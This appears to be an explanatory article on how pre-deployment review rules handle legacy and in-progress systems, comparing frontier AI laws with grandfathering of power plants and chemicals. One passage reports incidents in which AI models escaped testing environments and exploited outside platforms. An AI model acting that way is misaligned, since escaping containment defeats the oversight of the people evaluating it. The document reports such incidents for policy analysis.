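# Existing AI systems and special-case exemptions in pre-deployment review

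## Pre-deployment review and the systems that came before it

A pre-deployment review is an assessment of a system's risks or effects that must come before its release or first use. Governments require one for medicines, airliners, pesticides and large building projects, and in the past few years they have begun to ask artificial intelligence (AI) developers for something similar.

When a pre-deployment review requirement takes effect, people are already using some systems that were never reviewed, and developers have others half finished. Occasionally, a government also wants a particular project to go ahead without the delay. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how to handle all of these cases, and can do so badly even when the review itself is good.

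### A motorway and an AI model

In European law, the environmental impact assessment dates from a 1985 directive, which a 2011 directive replaced. The aim, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024), is to prevent pollution at its source instead of trying to counteract it later. A developer who wants to build a motorway must first report on the likely effects on people, wildlife, soil and water. The public and the environmental authorities then comment. The authority that grants consent must take the findings into account, but it may still approve a damaging road.

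The 2011 directive does not require an assessment for every project. It has two lists. Projects on the first carry an inherent risk of significant effects and must be assessed. For projects on the second, national authorities decide whether an assessment is needed based on each project's features. Any required assessment must come before consent, because an authority that learns of the harm after a road opens can do little except repair it.

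The nearest US equivalent for AI models is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff examine how new models could contribute to cyberattacks and to biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after public release, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that, with the new agreements, every major American frontier laboratory was taking part.

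*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-discussed proposal, recommended that the assessed risk determine whether a developer releases a model without restriction, releases it with added safeguards, or does not release it at all. It also recommended that developers repeat the assessment when significant new information about a model's capabilities came to light. Unlike a motorway, which stays roughly what the planners approved, a model can turn out to have abilities that nobody found before release, and users keep discovering techniques that get more out of it.

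### The life of a model

Where a review could attach is easiest to see by following one model from beginning to end.

Before training starts there is no model to test, so a review can only look at the planned size of the training run, the capabilities the developer expects and the security planned for the work. Anderljung and colleagues listed pre-training assessments among the stricter standards that frontier models might warrant, along with avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. Once training is under way, evaluators can test partly trained versions. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an expert panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment.

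Next, the developer's staff use the model internally, perhaps for months, to write code or help build its successor. The public has no access yet, but the model already poses risks. The governor's announcement referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A review conducted only at release would be too late to prevent such incidents. Illinois's new AI law partly addresses this problem. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must periodically submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

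Most existing rules apply when a model is released. A developer may give a model to selected partners first and to everyone else some weeks later, so a rule has to specify which of these events counts as the release. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, release is the last point at which a review can keep it out of circulation.

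After release, the developer retrains the model, connects it to new tools or changes its safeguards, and at some point the system differs enough from the one evaluators tested to need reassessment. A new assessment after release is called a re-review. An update, a serious incident, a new discovery about the model or a scheduled date can trigger one.

Finally, the developer retires the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer switches off access. A review could check what happens to the stored parameters, since the developer could otherwise put them back into service. If the model is open-weight, the developer can stop supporting it, but people can keep running copies for as long as they want.

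### What a rule tied to release leaves out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, shows the gap. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. An analysis for the California Legislature describes developers' central duty as publishing a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives the timing as before or at the same time as deployment. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the duty applies to deployments after 1 January 2026.

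So a model released in December 2025 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it, however capable it is and however many people still use it. This exemption will stop mattering if developers replace their models every few months and switch off the old ones. But open-weight models do not go out of use this way, and neither do models that businesses have built into their own products and see no reason to change.

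California has used two ways around the problem. One is to place a duty on the developer instead of on the release. SB 53 also requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework for their frontier models, and this duty applies even before their next release. The other is to cover systems that are already out. A separate California law on training data, summarised in the bill text hosted by CalMatters, requires developers to post documentation by 1 January 2026 for generative AI systems released on or after 1 January 2022. Documentation is a light burden, but safety testing a model that millions of people already rely on raises the harder question of what to do if the model fails.

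### The terms, and four things that are easy to confuse

The cut-off date determines whether a system counts as old or new. A legacy system is one already on the market or in use on that date. A project in progress has begun by then but is still awaiting approval, completion or release. A substantial modification is a change large enough to make a legacy system subject to review, though each law uses its own term and definition for it.

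Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier model" by what a model *could* do, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether it has dangerous capabilities. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first proxy. Several American laws now use that measure, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act uses a wider term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build into many products.

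Four legal arrangements can each leave a system on the market without a review, and people often confuse them. Suppose a country requires a safety test before release, with a cut-off date of 1 January, and a chatbot has been on sale there since the previous spring.

Grandfathering lets a chatbot that is already on sale remain on sale untested, either permanently or until its developer changes it. The name comes from American election laws of the 1890s and after, which exempted men from new voting tests if their ancestors had the right to vote before Black men gained it.

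A transition period also lets the chatbot stay on sale untested but, unlike grandfathering, only for a fixed time. After that, the chatbot must meet the new rule or leave the market. The EU AI Act, for instance, gives general-purpose models already on the market in early August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

If a statute excludes a category such as military systems, it excludes new and existing ones alike, and the dispute is then over where the category ends. The 1985 environmental directive did not cover projects serving national defence. In 1999 the Court of Justice considered whether this exclusion covered the conversion of an airfield near Bolzano, in northern Italy, which had been in military use since the 1920s and was to be opened to scheduled, charter and cargo flights. The Court read the exclusion narrowly, as covering only projects that mainly serve national defence, and this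 one was chiefly commercial.

In a special-case exemption, the law covers the chatbot, but a minister or other authority excuses it by name. Because this is a decision about a particular system, someone can be held responsible for it and, depending on the law, a court can examine the reasons. A waiver is narrower. It lets a developer omit one or more required safeguards, usually for a stated reason and period, while the other requirements still apply.

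The word "ministerial" can be confusing here because it has two nearly opposite senses. In countries with a cabinet government, a ministerial exemption is a special-case exemption granted by a minister, often with wide discretion. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a ministerial approval involves no discretion. The official checks an application against fixed standards, as with many ordinary building permits, and must approve it if it meets them. The statute excludes this whole category of approvals from environmental review because the official could not act on what the review found.

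### Frontier AI oversight in December 2026

Laws on frontier AI differ in whether they require approval, assessment or disclosure before release. Approval must come from someone other than the developer. Assessment means examining the risks, which the developer may be allowed to do alone. Disclosure means the developer must publish what it has done or found.

| Regime | Position in December 2026 | What it requires |
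|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with later dates for older models | Assessment by the developer for the most powerful models; documentation for the rest; no approval |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure, including of the developer's own risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | Disclosure, on the Californian pattern |
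| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| US federal testing | Voluntary | Nothing; the government assesses models that developers choose to submit |

The EU AI Act is primarily a product-safety law, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that general-purpose AI does not fit that approach and is treated separately. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, the Act requires a check before the product goes on the market. The provider usually does this check itself, but in some cases an outside body must certify the product. That certification is closer to approval than anything in the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

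The three American state laws are similar. IAPP's *The New Frontier* reports that New York's law began with quite different definitions, duties and penalties, but that the state amended it within months to align with California's. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the common idea: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies have powers to verify their claims. Illinois goes furthest by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks the company's compliance with the law and does not clear individual models for release. But because the audit is annual and not tied to model launches, it could also cover how a company handles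 models that predate the law.

All federal review before release is voluntary, including the testing window in a June 2026 executive order that expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) argues that this cannot last because developers may withdraw at any time and CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. Sexton also objects that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that relies on private auditors, requires no one to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. The government can act after release, as it did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. CNA's *US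 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

None of these regimes requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a general-purpose frontier model, so legacy status has limited value today. A developer whose model predates SB 53 avoids publishing one report, but the rest of the statute still applies to the company. Legacy status would matter more under the California panel's proposals, which CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes as a blueprint for state legislation. The proposals include mandatory tests by independent auditors and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the testing requirement applied only at release, a model launched a week before the cut-off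 date could avoid the test altogether.

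## The arguments for and against exempting existing systems

Lawyers and economists have argued about grandfathering since the 1970s, mostly over taxes, pollution and land use. The wider subject, which they call legal transitions, is what should happen to people who made a lasting decision under one rule when the government replaces it with another. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argues that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty a business faces, which suggests that owners should normally bear it. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) answers that exemption is sometimes right, because an owner who has already paid for one safeguard may add little by replacing it with a better one. The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, and much of their disagreement is about how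 long existing safeguards last and what it costs to change them.

### Reliance on the old rules

The most familiar argument for exemption is that it is unfair for the government to change the terms after an owner has spent money on a lawful system. According to Hsu (2006), this was part of the rationale when Congress exempted existing facilities from new air-pollution requirements in 1977. Supporters said a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment. American owners can also invoke the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), in *Prospective Grandfathering*, point out that even unsuccessful takings claims put political pressure on lawmakers, because the owners' grievance looks legitimate.

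Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, replies that the argument is circular. Owners can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments usually grant them, so owners' expectations cannot settle whether governments ought to grant them.

Kaplow also argues that expecting relief makes owners behave worse. For example, if the government compensates people for flood damage, they build too much on flood plains because somebody else bears part of the loss. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects protection if its product turns out to be dangerous will invest more in it than one that expects to absorb the loss. Owners who dislike the risk can insure against it, though large companies often have less need to because their many shareholders each carry a small part.

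All of this assumes, as Kaplow explicitly does, that the new rule is a good one. If a reform is a mistake, weakening it is a benefit. Protections for existing owners can also restrain officials who want to single out an opponent or an unpopular group. So someone who expects a government to review AI systems incompetently or vindictively has a better argument for exemption than someone who only points to money already spent. But the same fear is also a reason to oppose reviewing new systems.

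Shavell rejects the claim about discouraged investment for a different reason. A firm that meets a safety standard usually does not have to pay for the harm it still causes, so too many firms take up risky activities. If the prospect of stricter standards deters some of them, society mostly gains. In a later paper, Shavell accepts that the best standard is milder when owners cannot insure against the cost of a future rule, such as a petrol station owner who may have to replace the storage tanks. This supports a weaker requirement for such owners, but not a full exemption.

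### The cost of refitting

Cost is a better argument for exempting existing systems than reliance is. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, note that new pollution rules typically exempt existing sources because refitting them is expensive. Shavell's article explains when that expense justifies an exemption.

Suppose a factory has a safety device that holds the risk of an accident at 7 percent, and an accident would do $700,000 of damage. A newer device costs $20,000 and would lower the risk to 5 percent. Someone building a factory today should install the newer one. But the existing factory would cut its risk by only two percentage points, which is worth $14,000, so it should keep what it has. Now suppose an accident would do $900,000 of damage and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4 percent. The improvement is worth $27,000, so the existing factory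 should switch too.

Exemption is right, then, when changing costs more than the additional harm it would prevent. Small changes in the facts can reverse the answer. If the first factory would otherwise spend $9,000 maintaining its old device, the net cost of switching is only $11,000, and switching becomes worthwhile. If the second factory must spend another $8,000 on removal and redesign, switching costs $30,000, and the government should leave the factory alone. But if the owner later closes the factory for renovation, that additional expense might fall to $1,000, in which case the exemption should end. This is the economic reason for withdrawing legacy status after a substantial modification.

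The argument for exemption applies only to lasting safeguards, such as a smoke scrubber or the number of exits in a building. It does not apply to ongoing work, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, because the owner has to pay for that work every year, whatever was done before. The argument is also weaker if the owner never had a safeguard, because the first scrubber on a chimney delivers the full reduction in pollution. In that case, only the added difficulty of fitting it to a finished factory can justify an exemption.

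How long an exemption should last depends on whether its costs and benefits change over time. Shavell gives the example of a house that stands 30 feet from a road when a new rule requires 50. Moving the house will always be expensive and the benefit is mostly aesthetic, so a permanent exemption makes sense. An old power plant becomes more expensive to maintain while the available pollution controls improve. Shavell would either put a time limit on its exemption or require evidence to continue it.

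High refitting costs may excuse the owner of an existing AI system from rebuilding it, but not from having it tested. A review is not itself a safeguard, and it leads to refitting costs only if it finds something to fix. Testing a system already in use should cost about as much as testing one that is about to launch, and perhaps less, since its operating record is available.

### Dependent users and overstretched regulators

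Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American law consistently treats new and old products differently. Agencies screen new products, which manufacturers must show to be acceptable before selling them, but an agency must show that an old product is dangerous enough before setting standards for it. Huber thought the main cause was a belief in Congress that old risks are more expensive to regulate. Consumers complain when a familiar product disappears, and Congress passed a special act to keep the sweetener saccharin legal despite concerns about its safety. Few people complain about a product that never reaches the market, but Huber argued that this loss is just as real, for example when patients wait years for a drug that other countries have already approved.

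Suddenly withdrawing a system that people depend on can harm them. That harm matters when a government decides how to respond to a bad test result, but it is not a reason to avoid testing, because a system that many people depend on also exposes many people to its defects. A transition period gives users time to find an alternative, which they have no reason to look for if the exemption is permanent.

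Supporters of an exemption argue that a new agency with a small staff cannot examine everything at once, and that a backlog of old systems could delay the review of new ones. How serious this problem is depends on who has to produce the evidence. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency had to demonstrate a significant risk before imposing its stricter limit on benzene. By contrast, as Huber explained, a screening agency can refuse a licence simply because the applicant has not shown that the product is safe. So a law that exempts old systems from screening, but expects the regulator to act against dangerous ones, leaves an understaffed regulator with the harder job of proving the risk. The law could instead require owners to pay for the tests and submit the results, starting with the most widely used systems.

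Exemptions also take work to administer, because somebody has to establish when each system came into use and whether it has changed since. Shavell adds that regulators rarely know what a change would cost a particular owner. If they rely on average costs, they will exempt some owners who could adapt cheaply and impose excessive costs on others.

### A worked example

Critics of grandfathering worry most about how it affects the decision to replace an old system. In a hypothetical example, an old system costs its owner 100 a year and does 40 of harm to other people. A new system would do the same job for 90 and cause 25 of harm. Review would add 12 to the owner's annual cost and reduce the new system's harm to 10. The owner considers only their own costs.

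| Rule | Owner's cost with old system | Owner's cost with new system | Owner's choice | Harm to others | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 90 | New | 25 | 115 |
| Review of new systems only | 100 | 102 | Old | 40 | 140 |
| Review cost applies to both | 112 | 102 | New | 10 | 112 |

Reviewing only new systems produces the worst result, even though the review works well, because it makes the safer new system slightly more expensive than the dangerous existing one, so the owner keeps the old one. Nash and Revesz make the same point about polluting plants. Exempt plants have an incentive to stay open longer than they would with no environmental regulation. Bruce Huber writes that, in extreme cases, this leads to more pollution than if the law had never changed. Researchers have since measured the effect at American power plants.

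The result depends on the review costing more than the 10 the owner saves by switching. If it cost 8, the owner would replace the old system despite the exemption, and the total would be 108. Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011), in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief*, conclude that legislators should design the new rule and the transition rule together, because a strict standard achieves little if hardly anyone enters the market to meet it. In the example, a weaker review that cost 9 and reduced harm only to 14 would bring the total to 113, so the weaker review does far better than the stricter one when combined with an exemption.

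Temporary exemptions can be expensive too. Each year the owner keeps the old system because of the exemption costs society 25 more than having no rule. Once the exemption ends, the review saves only 3 a year compared with no rule, so making up for one year's delay would take more than eight years.

Shavell defends grandfathering, but his test would not exempt this system, because the reviewed replacement costs the owner only 2 more than the old system and prevents 30 of harm. He defends exemptions that a well-informed regulator grants where change would be wasteful, while the critics mostly attack the blanket exemptions that legislatures actually enact. Both sides agree that there should be no grandfathering under strict liability, where an owner pays for all the harm a system causes. The old system would then cost its owner 140, and the new one 115 without review and 112 with it, so the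 owner would choose the reviewed system without being required to. In practice, though, victims may be unable to trace the harm, and the owner may be unable to pay for it.

The comparison also assumes that the government can regulate old systems, which legislators may be unwilling to allow. If the only realistic alternative to a law with an exemption is no law, the figures are 140 with the law and 115 without it, so the law is still the worse option. If the review costs 8, however, the figure with the law falls to 108, and accepting the exemption would be sensible.

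### Incumbents and the rush to qualify

Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation* offers a political explanation for stricter rules on new facilities. Existing firms want to keep competitors out, and legislators can protect their constituents by putting most of the burden on factories not yet built. The exempt firms may even end up better off than before the law. Kaplow notes that a product ban that applies only to new manufacturers protects existing ones from competition.

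None of this proves that a particular exemption is wrong, since it may be needed to get any law passed. *Grandfathering Coal* (2016) traces the exemption for existing power plants to political compromises. Kaplow answers that such bargains can overcome opposition to bad laws as easily as to good ones, and that the people who get relief may simply be the influential ones. Interest groups also have more reason to seek privileges if they expect to keep them or be compensated for losing them.

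When relief is unavoidable, Kaplow would generally compensate the producers of a hazardous product rather than exempt them. Compensation lets the government remove the product from use, while grandfathering leaves existing producers in business. Delaying the rule for everyone is worse still, because it exempts new producers too. Kaplow would rather apply most of a rule immediately than all of it later, since the final increases in strictness usually add the least benefit.

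A future cut-off date also encourages a rush, because anyone with a project under way can avoid the rule by finishing early. Shavell notes that a firm might enter a harmful activity sooner than it otherwise would to secure exempt status, which makes grandfathering desirable less often. A government can prevent the rush by setting the cut-off date at or before the day it announces the proposal. Kaplow goes further for hazards that were always present but are new to the regulator, arguing that applying the rule to past conduct gives manufacturers a reason to investigate their own products before a regulator does. But owners who could not have discovered the hazard will see this as unfair, and some legal systems restrict retroactive rules.

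### Applying the arguments to AI models

These authors had factories, buildings and consumer products in mind. AI models differ in ways that weaken some of their arguments and strengthen others.

Reliance on a model is a weak reason to exempt it if its developer expects to replace it within months. By the end of a two-year transition period, the developer will probably have moved most customers to a newer one. Businesses that have built products on the model have a better claim, since they did not design it and may need time to test a replacement. But their claim is only to adequate notice, which a transition period provides.

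The cost of refitting depends partly on whether a safeguard is outside the model or trained into it. Developers run input filters, misuse monitoring and customer checks continuously, and can usually tighten them for an old model as well as a new one. These safeguards resemble Shavell's tank inspections, and past practice gives no reason to exempt them. Behaviour trained into the model's parameters lasts, and it may be impossible to remove one dangerous ability without damaging others. Refitting could then cost as much as building a new model, and the EU makes some allowance for this difficulty in its treatment of older models. But a model should not stay in use just because its developer cannot repair it. The remaining options are to restrict it, withdraw it or accept the risk, and withdrawal costs relatively little when a good replacement is already on sale. An open-weight model cannot be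 withdrawn, so a review can do little more than warn people and help them prepare.

Keeping a model online costs little, which changes the worked example. Suppose the old system costs its owner 85 instead of 100. The owner then keeps it even with no rule, for a total of 125. Adding 12 for review raises the owner's cost to 97, still below the 102 for a reviewed new system, so the owner still keeps it. If the review changes nothing about the old system, the total rises to 137 and the money spent on review is wasted. Making owners pay for review will not drive out old models that are this cheap to run. The regulator would also need the power to require better safeguards or withdrawal when a model fails.

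The fear that exemption preserves the most dangerous systems depends on new technologies being safer than the ones they replace. Peter Huber believed they almost always are, but this is less certain for AI. A new frontier model may have better safeguards than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because it can do more. If the new system in the example did 60 of harm without review and 45 with it, keeping the old one would cost society 140, while the reviewed replacement would cost 147. An exemption that slowed replacement would then do some good, at least before counting the extra benefits of a more capable model. Developers can also run both models at once, which adds the new risks to the old ones.

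Rapid turnover should remove many exempt models without any legal deadline. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a US advocacy group, Congress similarly expected that exempt power plants would eventually close from age or install modern controls when their owners upgraded them. Models hosted by a developer go out of date much faster than power plants, but for open-weight and embedded models the expectation is no more reliable than it was for coal plants.

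Limited regulatory capacity is less of an obstacle to reviewing existing frontier models, because a few companies make most of them and a regulator could begin with those that have the most users. It is a serious obstacle if the rule covers every modified copy of an open-weight model. The incumbency argument also takes a different form, because the companies that own the existing models will build many of the new ones and will have to submit those for review. The exemption puts a newcomer at a disadvantage, because its first model must pass a test that its rivals' current products avoided.

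The rush to qualify for an exemption is probably a bigger danger for AI than for power plants. A developer with an almost finished model can beat a deadline by cutting short its own safety tests and releasing the model a few weeks early, whereas nobody can build a power plant a few weeks early. Exempt status has little value for a model that will be obsolete within a year, unless the developer can keep retraining and extending it without losing the exemption. A loose definition of substantial modification would therefore make the rush worse.

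## What happened when other regimes exempted existing products

The theory predicts that owners will keep exempt systems longer than they otherwise would. American power plants offer the best test, because Congress exempted existing plants in the 1970s and the government has kept detailed records of how long boilers ran, what they burned and when they closed. It is harder to establish cause from the evidence on chemicals and medical devices, but both cases involve problems that did not arise with power plants.

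### Power plants: the rule and the exempt stock

From 1971, new coal boilers in the United States could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet that limit by buying low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a permit before construction starts. Large new boilers now also had to remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to strip the gas from the exhaust.

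*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Between 2002 and 2014, getting a permit for a new coal boiler took more than 16 months on average. Existing boilers needed neither a permit nor a scrubber unless their owners made a major modification that significantly increased emissions. They still had to meet state pollution limits, which were usually milder, and from the 1990s they had to take part in a national market for sulphur dioxide allowances.

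More than 40 percent of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still operating in 2018, although lawmakers had expected exempt plants to close from age. They assumed that a boiler lasted about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants that were already more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* that 1,485 generating units dating from 1978 or earlier were still in service in 2010. They made up 43 percent of all units burning fossil fuels and produced 45 percent of the electricity from such fuels, but 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide.

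The exemption accounts for only part of that difference. Nearly all the electricity from the older units came from coal, while many newer units burned natural gas, which releases very little sulphur dioxide. *Air Pollution* (2002), an earlier GAO report, is more useful because it compares the emissions of units built before 1972 with what the 1970s standards for new units would have allowed. Only 36 percent of the older units exceeded the sulphur dioxide limit, but the excess came to 2.13 million tons in 2000, about a third of the older units' total emissions. This calculation assumes that the older units would have produced the same amount of electricity without the exemption, although their owners might have closed some of them years before.

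### How much longer exempt boilers lasted

Exempt boilers ran for fewer hours than newer ones and were more likely to have closed, but this simple comparison gives the wrong answer because exempt boilers were also older and smaller. Bialek and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, size, location, fuel prices and other sulphur rules when they compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review. They used records on 1,238 coal boilers from 1985 to 2017, of which 542 retired, and compiled their own history of state pollution limits, which earlier researchers had left out.

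*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) is the team's revised version of the paper. The effect has the same direction in both versions but differs in size.

| Estimated effect of the exemption | 2022 working paper | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in a boiler's chance of retiring each year | 1.5 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
| Additional hours of operation per year | About 800 | About 1,150 |
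| Harm from the additional sulphur dioxide | $65 billion in 1998, the worst year | Up to $2.5 billion a year |

According to the published estimate, the exemption cut a boiler's yearly chance of retirement by 60 percent, from roughly 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would be retired within about 17 years without the exemption and about 43 years with it.

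The estimate of harm is much less certain. It fell by a factor of 26 between versions even though both effects on operation grew. The working paper attributed 1.6 million tons of sulphur dioxide to the exemption in 1998, so its $65 billion estimate works out to about $40,000 of harm per ton. The total rises or falls in proportion to that per-ton value.

It is harder to establish that the exemption caused the delay, because nearly all exempt boilers are older than the others and no statistical adjustment can fully separate age from legal status. The working paper gives some reasons to think it did. Owners had little opportunity to qualify by starting construction early, since the cut-off date came soon after the law and coal boilers take years to plan. If newer boilers were also more efficient, that should have made them last longer, so the comparison would understate the exemption's effect.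 The effect was also weaker in states with strict limits, as would be expected if the exemption caused the delay, because exemption from the federal rule saved owners less money there.

*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) compared plants across counties and found mixed evidence. Units in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire, even though new plants face tougher requirements in counties that fail air-quality standards, which should make existing plants there more valuable and delay their closure. But units in failing counties stayed open longer if most other counties in the state also failed, perhaps because the owner could not easily build a replacement somewhere with milder rules. Bushnell and Wolfram called this evidence suggestive. The effect may be absent in other industries. Bialek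 and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant link between the exemption and the age of printing and paint factories.

### Whether the exemption increased pollution

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, built a model of the owner's decision and used it to simulate different laws. It covers the 1970s emission standards for new boilers, not New Source Review. Each year the owner chooses whether to replace the boiler, whether to add a scrubber, which coal to buy and how much fuel to burn. The year's profit is:

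revenue − cost of a replacement − cost of a scrubber − extra cost of clean coal − τ × u × (e/m)

Here e is emissions, m is fuel burned, and τ is an imaginary tax that represents the cost of meeting the standard. The variable u is 0 for an exempt boiler, whose owner pays none of this tax, and 1 for any other boiler. A replacement boiler is never exempt, so an owner who scraps an exempt boiler takes on the tax for good, which makes delaying replacement attractive.

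Heutel fitted the model to about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87 percent were exempt. In the simulation that ended the exemption in 1985, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 emissions were 60 percent lower than under the actual law.

Heutel then kept the exemption and made the standard for new boilers 10 percent stricter. Owners of exempt boilers kept them longer, as the theory predicts. But emissions fell by 10 percent, because most of the replacements they put off would have been new coal boilers, which are far dirtier than oil or gas boilers. Loosening the standard by 10 percent led to more new boilers and 4 percent more pollution.

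A rule that exempts existing plants can delay their replacement and still reduce pollution. Heutel cites an earlier estimate that power plant emissions would have been 34.6 percent higher without regulation, and none of this research shows that the Clean Air Act made the air dirtier than it would have been with no law. The studies do support the conclusion that the same law would have achieved much more without the exemption.

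Even there, the estimates are similar in size, but the reductions come from different sources. The 2022 working paper found that ending the exemption would have cut emissions from the older boilers by up to 70 percent, compared with Heutel's 60 percent. The working paper assumes that the country would have generated the same amount of electricity from coal, so its reduction comes from cleaner coal plants. In Heutel's simulation, the reduction comes mostly from owners switching to oil and gas. Both results also depend on correctly separating the effect of exempt status from the effect of age. To do this, Heutel relied on boilers aged 15 to 25, only some of which were exempt, but could not find out why some were exempt and others were not. If owners with unusually high clean-up costs had lobbied successfully for exempt status, the model would overstate the standard's effect.

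### What owners did when the exemption came under threat

For two decades the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely enforced the rule that a major modification ends exempt status. In 1998 it began asking utilities about past work on their plants, and in 1999 and 2000 the government sued over 46 of those plants. The sudden change let researchers compare plants whose owners stood to lose a lot from enforcement with other plants.

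Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that the crackdown reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on emissions or other inputs. Their 2006 draft compared these plants with ones that already had scrubbers, whose owners would lose little without the exemption.

Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, did find an effect on emissions. They estimated each plant's risk of being sued by the government, based mainly on large past investments and increases in emissions, then tracked monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the oldest and dirtiest plants. Just before the lawsuits, emissions were about 10 percent lower at plants whose predicted risk of being sued was one standard deviation higher. At the plants the government sued, emissions fell by 18 percent on average.

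Both results may be right, since the researchers studied different groups of plants and measured the threat differently. Owners may respond to a credible threat by running a dirty plant more cleanly, but they may also stop investing in it. The second response is a drawback of any rule under which an upgrade triggers review.

The numerical estimates for boilers should not be applied to AI models. Boilers last for decades, and utilities delayed retiring them because the rule added many millions of dollars to the cost of a replacement. The finding on operating hours is more relevant. A scrubber costs money every hour it runs, so utilities had a reason to run exempt boilers more, even when they owned cleaner ones. Some AI safeguards also cost money per use, such as a second model that screens every request. If the law required these safeguards only for new models, a company could save money by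 sending more traffic to an old one, even if it planned to retire that model within the year.

### Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act

Since the late 1970s, manufacturers have had to notify EPA before producing a new chemical in the United States. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when this requirement began, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did not require companies to provide safety data on them. EPA could order testing or restrict a chemical, but it had to gather the evidence itself.

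EPA reviewed, tested or restricted only a small share of the 62,000 existing chemicals. GAO reported in 1994 that the agency had reviewed the risks of about 2 percent of them. *Chemical Regulation*, a GAO director's testimony to the Senate (Stephenson 2006), reports that EPA had by then required testing of fewer than 200 and had banned or limited five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals. The 1994 report gives a total of nine chemicals controlled under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

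EPA had difficulty restricting even asbestos, which causes lung cancer. It issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most uses, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1991 because the agency had not supported it with substantial evidence. GAO told Congress in 2009 that EPA believed it had to carry out extensive cost-benefit analysis before it could restrict any chemical. By then the European Union and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos.

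Economists cannot repeat their boiler comparison for chemicals, because EPA did not have to review any similar group of existing chemicals from the start. The counts also cannot show whether manufacturers kept using old chemicals to avoid submitting new ones for review. The review of new chemicals was fairly light. GAO found in 1994 that EPA usually had few if any test results for them and predicted their effects with mixed success.

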